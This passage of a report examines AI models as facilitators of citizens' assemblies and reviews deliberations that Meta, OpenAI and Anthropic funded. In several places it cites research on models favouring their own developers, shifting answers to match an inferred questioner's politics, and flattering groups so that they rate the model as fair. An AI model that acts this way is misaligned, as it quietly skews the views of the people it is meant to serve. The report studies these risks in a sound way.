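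This comparison covers only one event. An organizer's staff might run a few assemblies a year, but one popular model could run hundreds. If that model leans towards car-free streets, for example, it could push residents the same way in every town that uses it to consult them about traffic, and comparing the towns wouldn't reveal this either.

### How alike human facilitators are

No study seems to have measured ρ for facilitators. It is unlikely to be 0, because organizers often recruit facilitators from the same few professions, train them together and give them the same script. They may also have similar incomes and education, and they all work for the same employer. Spada and Vreeland suspect that moderators trained in conflict resolution guide groups towards agreement, which would be an example of a shared bias.

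*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much different people's errors overlap. In one test, people decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and an error meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people. Across this and two similar tests, Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to between four and six people whose errors were independent, which implies an average correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. But these people worked separately on short sentences, and facilitators with the same training and employer are probably more alike.

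### How alike different models are in their mistakes

Copies of one model have a ρ close to 1. They won't say exactly the same things to different groups, but they have the same tendencies. An organizer might hope to lower ρ by using models from several developers.

Kohli gave the same tests to nine models from seven families, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.33 to 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only two or three independent models. On the main test, errors were correlated almost as strongly between models from different families (0.39) as between models from the same family (0.44), and the most similar pair came from Anthropic and Google. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, but asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

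More accurate models also seem to share more of their mistakes, even when the models come from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, an analysis of several hundred models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random.

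More recent models fit this pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models. Leading models from different developers were about as alike (0.42) as three models from Google (0.40).

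Hossain and colleagues did find more variety between leading models and small models that anyone can download, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only 66 per cent of the time, and part of their independence probably comes from making many mistakes that a better model wouldn't. Using them as facilitators for the sake of variety would not be worthwhile if they often misunderstood what members said.

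### How alike their opinions are

Unlike most questions put to a mini-public, these tests have right answers. A facilitator's bias on migration or taxes is therefore more likely to resemble a model's political opinions than its mistakes about sentences in these tests.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) had eight models write texts on 212 political issues in late 2024 and found their leanings "remarkably similar". *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise before Sweden's 2026 election, with 107 policy proposals and one model from each of six developers. It scored each model from −2 (against a proposal) to 2 (in favour), and the average correlation between two models' scores was about 0.77, or about 0.85 without Grok.

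If facilitation bias were that similar across models, using six of them would hardly help. With σ = 6, the typical bias would fall only from 6 points to 5.4. At the correlation of 0.39 from Kohli's main test, the bias would fall to 4.2.

The Swedish figure probably overstates the similarity in bias, because some proposals are easier to defend than others, whoever writes about them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of earlier research, which compared models' answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt, though not all of it did.

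Comparing models with people who answer the same questions avoids this problem. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared 66 models' answers to a Swiss election questionnaire with those of 184 members of parliament. Answers from leading models in 19 families agreed with one another more (92.3 per cent) than those of politicians from the same party did (88.6 per cent). The models' country of origin made no detectable difference.

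The models were less alike when they voted on real proposals. Barmettler also gave nine models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums, and eight answered often enough to compare. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 and Mistral on eight, whether the change was progressive or conservative, while most of the others voted yes about half the time. A mini-public's question is usually closer to a referendum than to a questionnaire, so different models might cancel out more of one another's bias than the questionnaire results suggest.

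Models can also differ widely on particular subjects. In the Swedish study, most models favoured introducing a third legal gender. The five models other than Grok had an average score of 0.83, while Grok scored −0.46. Grok was also stricter on migration and crime, and OpenAI's model mostly wrote balanced texts. *PoliticsBench* (2026) similarly placed seven of eight models left of centre and Grok slightly to the right. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models give more weight to care and fairness than Americans do, but that models from different developers also differ systematically from each other.

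All of this evidence is indirect, because nobody has measured the correlation between different models' effects on groups. The closest experiment is the one on charities, in which Gemini moved money away from the same charity under two different sets of instructions. That suggests an organizer can't create an independent facilitator just by rewriting the instructions, though a result for one charity is weak evidence.

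### Testing a single model beforehand

The best argument for a single model is that an organizer can test it thoroughly before any member arrives. Bruinsma and colleagues collected nearly 25,000 responses from most of the models in two weeks. An organizer could use the same method on a remit, for example by asking a model for hundreds of summaries of a discussion about closing a town centre to cars. If the summaries favoured the closure, the organizer could change the instructions and run the test again. It is much harder to check whether a training day has made 20 people less biased, because no person could run the same discussion 500 times without remembering the earlier ones.

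Parisi and colleagues also point out that using the same facilitator for every group removes variation between facilitators, which makes it easier to compare different instructions. Every group also gets the same treatment, so none has a worse facilitator than the others.

Tests on written answers may not predict what happens in a discussion. In the Swiss study, a model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which parties it would side with in the referendums, though a sample of eight models could have revealed only a strong relationship. A model's votes could also change with the language. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four national languages on 98 per cent of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only 50 per cent. A model that an organizer has tested in German may behave quite differently in an Italian-speaking group.

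Models also adapt their answers to the apparent politics of the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models leaned left by default but moved to the right when the person asking seemed conservative, and moved much less to the left when the person seemed progressive. A test that gives no sign of who is asking could therefore find a lean that disappears in a conservative group, or miss a tendency to agree with whichever side dominates the group.

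A better test would use real discussions. The organizer could pay volunteers to discuss the remit in a pilot, with the model in half of the groups, chosen at random. If each group chooses between two options, the organizer would need about 90 groups with the model and 90 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 70 per cent in the share of groups choosing one option. Detecting a shift from 50 to 60 per cent would take almost 400 of each. Measuring each member's opinion on a scale before and after the discussion would reduce these numbers. Few cities could afford this for one assembly, but organizers who use the same model could share the cost.

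The results apply only to the model version the organizer tested. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that developers can change a model without changing its name, so the organizer needs to use the same fixed version in the pilot and the event.

Correcting a bias also requires a baseline. Groups without a facilitator are an obvious choice, but their most confident members may dominate. If the model makes speaking time more equal and opinions shift as a result, undoing the shift would restore those members' advantage. Before correcting a shift, the organizer should find out whether it comes from the model's wording, its summaries or who gets to speak.

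### Making a shared bias visible

An organizer can detect common bias by randomly assigning each group a human facilitator, one of several models or no facilitator. Comparing the models shows where they differ. Comparing them with the human facilitators can show a bias that the models share, and comparing both with the groups that have no facilitator can show a bias that models and people share.

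The models should come from different developers and, ideally, give different answers on the subject. For a remit on migration, the Swedish results suggest that Grok and Claude would be a more informative pair than Claude and Gemini. Even if the two models' biases cancelled out overall, the organizer should publish the results for each model, because an opposite bias at another table does not help members whose own facilitator is biased.

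An assembly of 100 people has only about 14 tables. If organizers divided these among four or five kinds of facilitator, they could detect only a very large effect. They could combine results from many assemblies that use the same models. Alternatively, a single assembly could rotate facilitators between topics, so that each group has a model for one topic, a person for another and nobody for a third. If the order is random, each group partly serves as its own comparison, though habits picked up from one facilitator may carry over to the next session.

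## Deliberations that AI developers pay for

Since 2022, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have asked members of the public how AI products should behave. Some of these exercises were deliberative polls, with briefings, small groups and experts. Others were surveys or interviews, in which participants did not discuss the questions with each other. Each company usually set the question about its own products and always decided what to do with the answers.

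### Meta's Community Forums

Meta calls its deliberative polls Community Forums. It lists a 257-person pilot on climate misinformation in 2022, a much larger forum that year on harassment in the metaverse (its shared virtual-reality spaces), and two forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024.

The 2023 forum brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend of online discussion. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, ran it with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Participants considered 38 proposals, such as whether chatbots should respond to users' emotions or have romantic relationships with them. Meta chose the four countries, all of which had many Meta users. The polling firm YouGov recruited people from its opt-in online panels,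 and Stanford's automated platform ran the small groups. An advisory committee vetted the briefing and supplied many of the experts.

A control group of 1,108 people answered the same surveys without taking part. Chang and colleagues compared the two groups' changes on 36 proposals in each country, for a total of 144 comparisons. Thirty were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about seven, so the event did change opinions. In one of the clearest changes, participants turned against chatbots using past conversations without the user's knowledge, a result unwelcome to any company that wants to use people's data freely. On a scale from 0 to 10, they moved against it by 1.1 points more than the control group in Brazil and by about half a point more in Spain and the United States.

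The German results are harder to interpret because participants and the control group differed before the event. Participants gave an average of 4.0 to chatbots using people's online activity to personalize conversations, while the control group gave 5.0. The organizers had assigned people at random, but only about 40 per cent of the Germans they invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually wary of data collection. The largest German shift was 1.0 point towards chatbots relying on national organizations for information. Participants had started 0.7 points below the control group on that question, so part of the shift may be unusually low answers moving back towards the average.

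The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose, by 4 to 9 percentage points in each country. This doesn't prove that the briefing was slanted, and participants also became more likely to agree that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data. The share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points, because many people tried one after the invitation. A deliberation can therefore introduce people to a chatbot company's product even if it is perfectly fair.

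Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, used the 2022 and 2023 forums to test whether participants had really reconsidered their views. They ranked people by their answers to each question before and after the event. The ranking stays the same if everyone moves two points in the same direction, but it changes if some supporters and sceptics switch sides. Rankings changed more among participants than in the control group on 97 per cent of the questions in 2022 and 93 per cent in 2023.

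This is good evidence that participants did more than drift together. But it can't rule out sponsor influence, because a slanted briefing that moved everyone by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged.

### How Meta phrased its questions

The 2023 forum asked what principles should guide chatbots, which left participants a fairly wide choice of answers. The 2024 forum, with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, asked how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) should "provide proactive, personalized experiences". A participant who wanted agents to wait for instructions and treat everyone alike would have had to reject the question's premise.

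Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these countries broadly "supports a vision for personalized AI", and links this support to the company's plans for "personal superintelligence". Participants attached conditions, including openness about data and control over it. But support expressed at a forum about how to personalize AI is weak evidence that people want personalization. A better test would have included a proposal for agents that remember nothing unless the user asks them to.

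Meta looks for topics that are important, involve difficult trade-offs and affect more than one product. These criteria are sensible, but they keep participants away from the decisions that would be easiest to check afterwards, such as whether to withdraw a particular chatbot.

### What Meta changed

Before the metaverse forum, Meta's *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) described the recommendations participants would make as non-binding. Meta now credits the forum with a "direct role" in adding mute assist, which uses automatic speech detection, to its virtual worlds. This is Meta's most specific claim about the forum's influence, but Meta had limited the forum to closed virtual spaces and describes mute assist as a tool for public ones. The discussion may still have encouraged the change, since people who worry about harassment in private spaces probably also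 worry about it in public ones.

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that the forum's findings guided notifications that tell users about AI activity, informed the company's approach to chatbot memory, and helped a design team choose a more neutral default style for AI agents. Meta doesn't list proposals it declined, so outsiders can't calculate an adoption rate. They also can't tell which changes the company would have made anyway, a problem that affects the Spanish councils' figures too.

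Meta's summary of the results was less careful than Stanford's analysis. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Meta's governance director, Broxmeyer (2024), writes that most participants would let chatbots use past conversations if users know about it, and that agreement rose "as a result of the deliberations". But compared with the control group, agreement rose significantly only in Spain. It hardly changed in Brazil or the United States and fell slightly in Germany. Support for a stricter version, which would also let users see and delete their chat history, rose in three countries, but Broxmeyer left that version out of the list of key findings.

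The forums also left many of Meta's rules untouched. In September 2025, after press reports on Meta's internal guidelines for AI, Siu (2025) wrote in *Let the Public Govern AI* that a small group of people often decides such rules "behind closed doors". This criticism came from one of Meta's partners, since Siu is the associate director of the Stanford lab that runs the forums.

### The multi-company forum on AI agents

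In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profit organizations vetted the briefing, and some also answered participants' questions as experts. They included the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways to involve the public in decisions about AI.

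With six companies involved, none could easily demand a result that favoured its own product over a rival's. But all six would benefit if people used more agents. The American budget forums were similar, in that all three foundations behind them paid for a day on the deficit. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* lists both commercial and public aims for the forum, which were to improve "product market fit", build trust and legitimacy with users, and help the industry develop standards. Finding out what customers want is a respectable aim, but it requires different questions from finding out what the public would allow. One of the forum's two guiding questions was where users see the most value in agents.

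Participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if agents had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them from location or language.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports these findings but names no change to a product, possibly because Meta wrote it only four months after the event. Having six companies involved also makes it harder to hold any of them responsible, because each can wait for the others to act first. Stanford has announced a second forum for 2026 with more companies.

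### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge responses to prompts on sensitive subjects. They all had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Participants didn't read the Spec, hear from experts or talk to one another, so this was a survey and not a deliberation. It worked as follows:

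1. OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and generated four possible responses to each.
2. Each participant ranked the responses to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings.
3. A model ranked the same responses according to the Spec.
4. Where the model and the participants disagreed, OpenAI looked for a change to the Spec that would bring them closer.
5. Staff reviewed the proposed changes and decided which to adopt.

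OpenAI tried two methods for the fourth step. In one, a model proposed changes and tested whether each would make the model's rankings agree better with the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read everything with many more participants.

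The model's rankings matched participants' about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of responses ranked in the same order, random guessing would match 50 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI itself gives a reason to be cautious about reading the 80 per cent as public approval of the Spec. The model that applied the Spec had already learned from data on human preferences. If the Spec gave no guidance on a prompt, the model could still choose the response that people usually like. The participants would probably agree with that choice, and OpenAI would count this as agreement with the Spec.

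OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. Its reviewers considered whether permissive rules could allow manipulation on a mass scale, and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. Both concerns are serious, but the participants had no chance to consider the risk of mass manipulation. OpenAI had asked them about one prompt at a time, and someone judging a single political message has no reason to think about a campaign ordering a million of them. In a deliberation, the participants could have heard the company's concern and said whether they still wanted the change.

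OpenAI also says that it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec, especially those that apply across its whole platform, so the public had the least influence on the highest-ranking rules. OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so they could not say whether the proposals matched what they meant. Similarly, the Irish assembly's members never voted on the government's care clause.

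### Anthropic's experiment and OpenAI's grants

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in one respect, because it refined a model on principles collected from the public. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, recounts that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected these principles from roughly 1,000 Americans in 2023. Anthropic called this Collective Constitutional AI, after its practice of training models on a written "constitution". It found that the refined model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of the standard version. Landemore counts the project as a consultation rather than a deliberation in which people respond to one another in real time.

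The experiment shows that a developer can turn public input into a working model, which no outside assembly could do alone. But it didn't become Anthropic's normal practice. A small internal team wrote the constitution that the company published in January 2026, with contributions from the model and a few outside experts. The experiment's less biased model also doesn't prove that the process was fair, since a handful of experts might have written principles that reduced bias just as much.

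OpenAI's 2023 programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, gave grants to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public views on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

### The jobs that developers kept

The table compares who did each job in three of the exercises. Some entries for the 2025 forum are based on Meta's general account of how its forums work. A dash means the job did not exist.

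| Job | Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | Multi-company forum, 2025 | OpenAI's survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the question | Meta | Stanford and the companies | OpenAI |
| Paid | Meta | Not named in Stanford's announcements | OpenAI |
| Chose the sample | Meta (countries) and YouGov (people) | Stanford and polling firms | OpenAI |
| Wrote the briefing | Meta, Stanford and outside experts | Meta, Stanford and outside experts | – (OpenAI chose the prompts) |
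| Reviewed the briefing | Advisory committee | Academics and non-profits | – |
| Supplied experts | Advisory committee, for the most part | Some of the briefing's reviewers | – |
| Facilitated | Stanford's software | Stanford's software | – |
| Analysed the data | Stanford | Stanford | OpenAI, partly with its own models |
| Decided uptake | Meta | Each company | OpenAI |
| Published | Full results, with a control group | Results | Method, data and proposed changes |

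Meta kept control of the question and the response, but gave outsiders most of the work in between. This makes it hard for the company to slant the discussion, and Stanford's report contains results that critics can use. As in France and Ireland, though, a commissioner that controls the question and the response can get much of what it wants without interfering in the discussion. OpenAI kept all the jobs that its survey required, but it published the data, so others can at least repeat the analysis.

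The partners may also be less independent than they look in the table. Stanford's lab has run several forums with Meta and wants to run more, so it has the same reason as any hired organizer to keep its client happy.

### One company as subject, facilitator and analyst

The electricity companies in Texas had a stake in the answers, but an AI developer can supply the product under discussion and also the system that runs the conversation and the tool that analyses the results.

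OpenAI came close to this in its survey. Its models produced responses for people to judge, applied the company's rules to those responses, looked for disagreements and drafted new rules. OpenAI warns that the results can depend on which model does the ranking. If that model applies a vague rule in the way most favourable to the company, even if nobody intended it, the survey will find fewer disagreements and the staff will have fewer changes to consider.

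In 2025 Anthropic acted as both sponsor and interviewer, using an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users of its model Claude how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews took a week and covered 159 countries and 70 languages, which would have been impractical with human interviewers. But everyone interviewed had chosen to use Claude, so people who avoid AI were left out. Some users may also have been reluctant to criticize AI to an AI. Anthropic could have tested for this by assigning a few hundred users at random to a human interviewer.

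When one system conducts every interview, there is also no other interviewer to compare it with, so its bias is harder to detect. The same problem arises when one model runs every table. The bias might be considerable. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society in the survey. Such a model could select the wrong answers from a million for the summary, especially if the question is what values a model should have.

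A developer doesn't have to combine these roles. Meta builds its own language models, but Stanford's platform ran Meta's forums and Stanford's researchers analysed the answers.

### The argument over independence

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress on the most powerful models and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that this isn't enough. The companies engage the evaluators and define the risk levels the evaluators check against, so a rival company has little reason to trust a favourable verdict, and a rival government has even less.

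Landemore and Tang compare the race between AI developers to a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together will catch a stag, but each can leave at any time to catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag and leave only if they fear that the others will leave first. On this view, developers would slow down if they were sure their rivals were doing the same. They need a way to verify this and a witness everyone believes, so Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly independent of the leading developers and national governments.

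If that is the assembly's purpose, a developer can't sponsor it, no matter how scrupulous the organizer is. An assembly that OpenAI paid for might judge OpenAI fairly, but Anthropic and the Chinese government would have to trust OpenAI that the judgment was fair.

Landemore also makes the best argument for involving developers. In her essay on giving people a say, published a month earlier, she suggests that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to organize a worldwide consultation. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and no government or international body can reach so many people at once. Landemore wants the companies to start with a quick consultation through their models. Online deliberations and then citizens' assemblies would follow, and these could correct or replace the consultation's results. The two essays are compatible, because asking people what they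 want from AI requires reach, but someone independent has to judge whether companies keep their promises.

Developers can also offer things that an outside organizer can't. They know how people use their products and what their unreleased models can do, and they can change a model's behaviour without waiting for a law. An independent assembly might write excellent chatbot rules that no company adopts. But this argument would be stronger if developers had bound themselves to act on the results. Meta called its forum's recommendations non-binding, and OpenAI left the final decision to its own staff.

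The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that civil society should write the rules rather than developers, because only an independent founder can bind the powerful. It also excludes universities, since the AI industry increasingly funds them. That would rule out some of the people who know most about running deliberations. A civil society group would also still need a government to enforce its rules, because independence doesn't give it any power over a company.

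Research on deliberation is not fully independent of the AI industry either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* observes that ideas about random selection and deliberation have inspired AI developers to fund research on democracy. Google DeepMind developed the Habermas Machine, and people who helped build Stanford's platform also co-wrote the study of how opinions changed in Meta's forums. Even the critics have ties to developers. Landemore advised OpenAI, and Tang is a fellow of the Collective Intelligence Project, which has worked with Anthropic. These ties don't show that anyone's conclusions are wrong, but anyone looking for experienced organizers without them will find few.

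The choice of sponsor probably has most effect on which questions people get to answer. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and the construction of data centres until there are safeguards. These were quick answers to a survey question, and people might well change their minds after hearing the drawbacks of a pause. A deliberative poll would be a good way to find out. Yet Meta's forums on AI covered how chatbots and agents should behave, and OpenAI asked people which responses they preferred. A developer could sponsor a deliberation on whether to pause its own work, but the answer might cost it most of its business.

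An independent assembly could ask that question freely, but it would need a briefing on what the newest models can do. Much of that information belongs to the developers. If they refused to share it, the assembly would have to judge the pace of AI from outdated models.

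## Which safeguards carry over

Organizers developed their safeguards for human facilitators and for commissioners that don't make the product under discussion. The table shows the assumption behind each safeguard and whether it still holds when a language model facilitates or an AI developer pays.

| Safeguard | What it assumes | When a model facilitates | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
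| Balance review | Reviewers see what members will read | Fails, because the model writes new text | Weaker, because reviewers need the developer's data |
| Members choose witnesses | Members can find independent experts | Holds, unless the model filters the choice | Weaker, because many experts have ties to developers |
| Scripts and training | Facilitators do what the organizer taught them | Partly holds, but the developer trained the model | Fails if the developer's own model favours it |
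| Rotation | Facilitators differ | Fails for copies of one model | Holds for human facilitators |
| Observers and recordings | Someone can see or hear the bias | Better records, but small biases need statistics | Holds if the developer doesn't control the records |
| Participant ratings | Members notice unfair treatment | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Independent organizer | The organizer controls the process | Holds only if it controls the model | Weaker, because it may want the next contract |
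| Public lottery | The pool is fair | Holds, but people wary of AI may decline | Holds, unless the pool is the company's users |
| Duty to respond | Ignoring members has a cost | Holds if members approve the text | Weaker, because nobody can vote a company out |

Only the doubt about participant ratings comes from experiments on how people judge AI. The other entries are inferences from how the safeguards work and from tests of models outside deliberation. Most of the fixes suggested below are also untested.

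Little published guidance covers deliberations paid for by an AI developer. The OECD's *What can governments do?* advises governments to audit AI tools, list them in public registers, disclose when they use them and give citizens a way to complain. This advice assumes that whoever commissions the deliberation can choose another supplier, but a developer would be its own supplier. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper for DemocracyNext, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) ask whether a tool leaves people better or worse at deliberating once they stop using it. This is a useful test, but a tool could pass it and still favour its maker.

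### Reviewing text that doesn't exist yet

An advisory board can approve a briefing because the text is finished, but a model facilitator writes during the discussion. In the charity experiment, the less talkative version of Gemini wrote about 120 words in five minutes. At that rate, a model facilitating 30 groups for six hours would write about 260,000 words, and nobody could check them before members read them.

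DemocracyNext's *AI Policy*, which covers the organisation's own work, requires a team member to review every AI output before it is used or shared. Live facilitation couldn't meet this requirement, but slower tasks can. A 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, worked in seven languages. At the end of the day, members received an AI summary in their own language that a facilitator had reviewed. Chwalisz and colleagues present this as a good use of AI, though one of them co-founded the company that makes the tool.

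Giving the model only approved documents is not enough. Sharoff warns that a model can override its reference documents, because it has learned from far more text than they contain. It could therefore repeat a claim that the board had removed from the briefing.

The safest fix is to let the software choose only from arguments that the board has approved, as with Stanford's nudges. If the model writes freely, the board can approve its instructions and read what it writes in rehearsals, and the organizer can compare every message with the briefing afterwards. That comparison would come too late for members who had already read any errors, but it would help anyone deciding how far to trust the result.

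When the developer pays, reviewers also need its data to check claims such as how often an assistant refuses harmless requests. The developer should share the figures with the board, or the briefing should label such claims as the developer's own.

Members can still choose their witnesses when a model facilitates. Chwalisz and colleagues approve of using AI to reduce members' questions for experts to a manageable number, because members still write the questions. But the AI could drop an awkward question, so members should see the full list and be able to restore anything on it.

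The developer's money is a bigger problem for this safeguard, because many experts have ties to AI companies. The developer could at least release former employees from confidentiality agreements for the hearing. ECNL, a non-profit that works on civic freedoms, advises teams assessing an AI system's effect on human rights to record their expertise and possible conflicts of interest. Witnesses and board members should record theirs too.

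### Scripts, training and rotation

An organizer can give a model a script, but the developer has already trained the model. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models protect their makers by asking 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable towards their own company than their treatment of the others would predict. The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

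The bias was modest. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean complete partiality. But members discussing when an assistant should refuse requests will probably mention stories like these, and a model that consistently downplays them could influence every group.

Models don't always favour their makers. *Value Leakage* (2026) showed models a post that sometimes named a company, and asked how likely it was that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Two GPT models gave the same estimate whether or not the post named OpenAI, and Gemini gave a slightly lower one when it named Google. OpenAI's models favoured the company in one test but not in the other, so an organizer has to test the model on the actual remit. Both tests also compare one company with its rivals, so they would not detect a bias towards the whole AI industry.

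Chwalisz and colleagues would keep a person in charge of each group even if the model were perfectly fair. They want more citizens to learn to facilitate, with AI taking notes and privately advising beginners. They also object to fixed speaking limits like those on Stanford's platform, because some people need longer to make a point. The Finnish trial found similar changes of opinion with and without human moderators, but that doesn't show whether members learn to facilitate. However, a city that can't afford 30 trained facilitators may have to choose between software and no deliberation.

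Rotating facilitators protects against their influence only if they differ, so moving groups between copies of one model provides no protection. Alternating between a model and a person would restore some protection.

### Recordings, repeated tests and ratings

Keeping records is easier with software than with people. Gelauff and colleagues point out that an online platform can store who said what and how the speaking queue moved, as well as the nudges. If a language model is used, the record should also include the model's version, its instructions and its private messages, which an observer in the group would not see.

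*New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) offers useful questions for reading such records, including whether the AI intervenes more on certain ideas and whether it gives some ideas more space in its summaries. Reading one transcript is unlikely to answer them. Finke and Casper stress that the partiality they found doesn't show in normal use and takes a fairly large statistical test to detect.

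An auditor can run such a test by giving the model the same moment in a discussion hundreds of times. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) objects that nobody can feasibly replicate the computation behind a model's output, because it involves trillions of parameters. This is a serious objection if members want to know exactly why a summary reads as it does, but an auditor looking for bias needs only enough outputs to see which way they lean.

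Simulated members are a poor substitute for people in these tests. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) cites evidence that groups of language models behave differently from human groups and fail to reproduce how conflicts develop. Transcripts of real discussions are better because an auditor can use them to see the model's next response, though not how the members would have reacted to it.

Participant ratings are the weakest of these checks. In the charity experiment, most people preferred having the facilitators that shifted their donations. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes experiments in which people thought the chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and the one that didn't was biased, although both were equally biased. A model that flattered every group could therefore be rated very fair. Parisi and colleagues add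 that developers often use people's preferences to train and select models, which rewards facilitators that merely feel effective.

Members can reliably judge some things, such as whether a summary misreports what they said. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes letting each participant challenge up to three clauses per round, with more challenges for people whose views the text underrepresents. Nobody has tested this. If it worked, the number of justified challenges from each side would be a better measure of bias than an average satisfaction score.

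### Control of the model, the draw and the reply

An organizer is not independent if the sponsor can change the facilitator overnight. The OECD advises governments buying AI tools to secure ownership of the data and the ability to opt out. An organizer using the developer's model needs both, plus a fixed version of the model and the right to switch it off and finish with human facilitators. Chwalisz and colleagues also want clearer information about a model's training data. Developers may refuse for commercial reasons, but they have less excuse for hiding the instructions given to the model.

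Public lotteries carry over almost unchanged, because the facilitator has no part in the draw. The remaining problem is who accepts the invitation. The OECD recommends in-person or low-tech alternatives for people with little access to digital tools, and these would also suit people who distrust AI. Organizers can also draw lots to decide other things, such as which groups get a human facilitator.

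A company can easily promise to respond, but its customers can't vote out its managers if they break that promise. ECNL advises securing senior leaders' commitment to act on an assessment's findings, even if that means stopping the system. A contract could set a deadline for the response and name an outside body to judge it.

For some recommendations, anyone can check whether the company did what it promised. If members want an assistant to answer questions about safe doses of medicines, an auditor can send it the same 500 questions before and after the deliberation. The French convention's members had no test this simple to check whether the government had done what they asked.

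### A developer-funded deliberation on refusals

Suppose a developer funds a deliberation on when its assistant should refuse a request. The 300 members meet in groups of ten, and the developer wants its own model to facilitate. Members answer a confidential questionnaire before and after, so the model doesn't record their decisions. The organizer could divide the work as follows, though none of the published guidance prescribes this exact arrangement and nobody has tested it as a whole.

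| Task | Who does it | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Developer, in advance, through an account it can't freeze | Contract and budget |
| Set the remit | Developer proposes; advisory board approves and can add questions | Every draft, with reasons for changes |
| Select the members | Organizer, by lottery from the general public | Quotas, response rates, volunteers' views on AI |
| Write the briefing and questionnaire | Organizer; critics of the company nominate half the board | Drafts and unresolved objections |
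| Choose witnesses | Members; the board fills gaps | Candidates, votes, ties to AI companies |
| Supply the model | Developer, in one fixed version | Version, settings and full instructions |
| Run the model and keep the records | Organizer | Everything the model wrote, including private messages |
| Facilitate | The model in 20 groups and trained people in 10, assigned by lottery | Results for each group |
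| Analyse the answers | University team without funding from the developer | Analysis plan beforehand, anonymous data afterwards |
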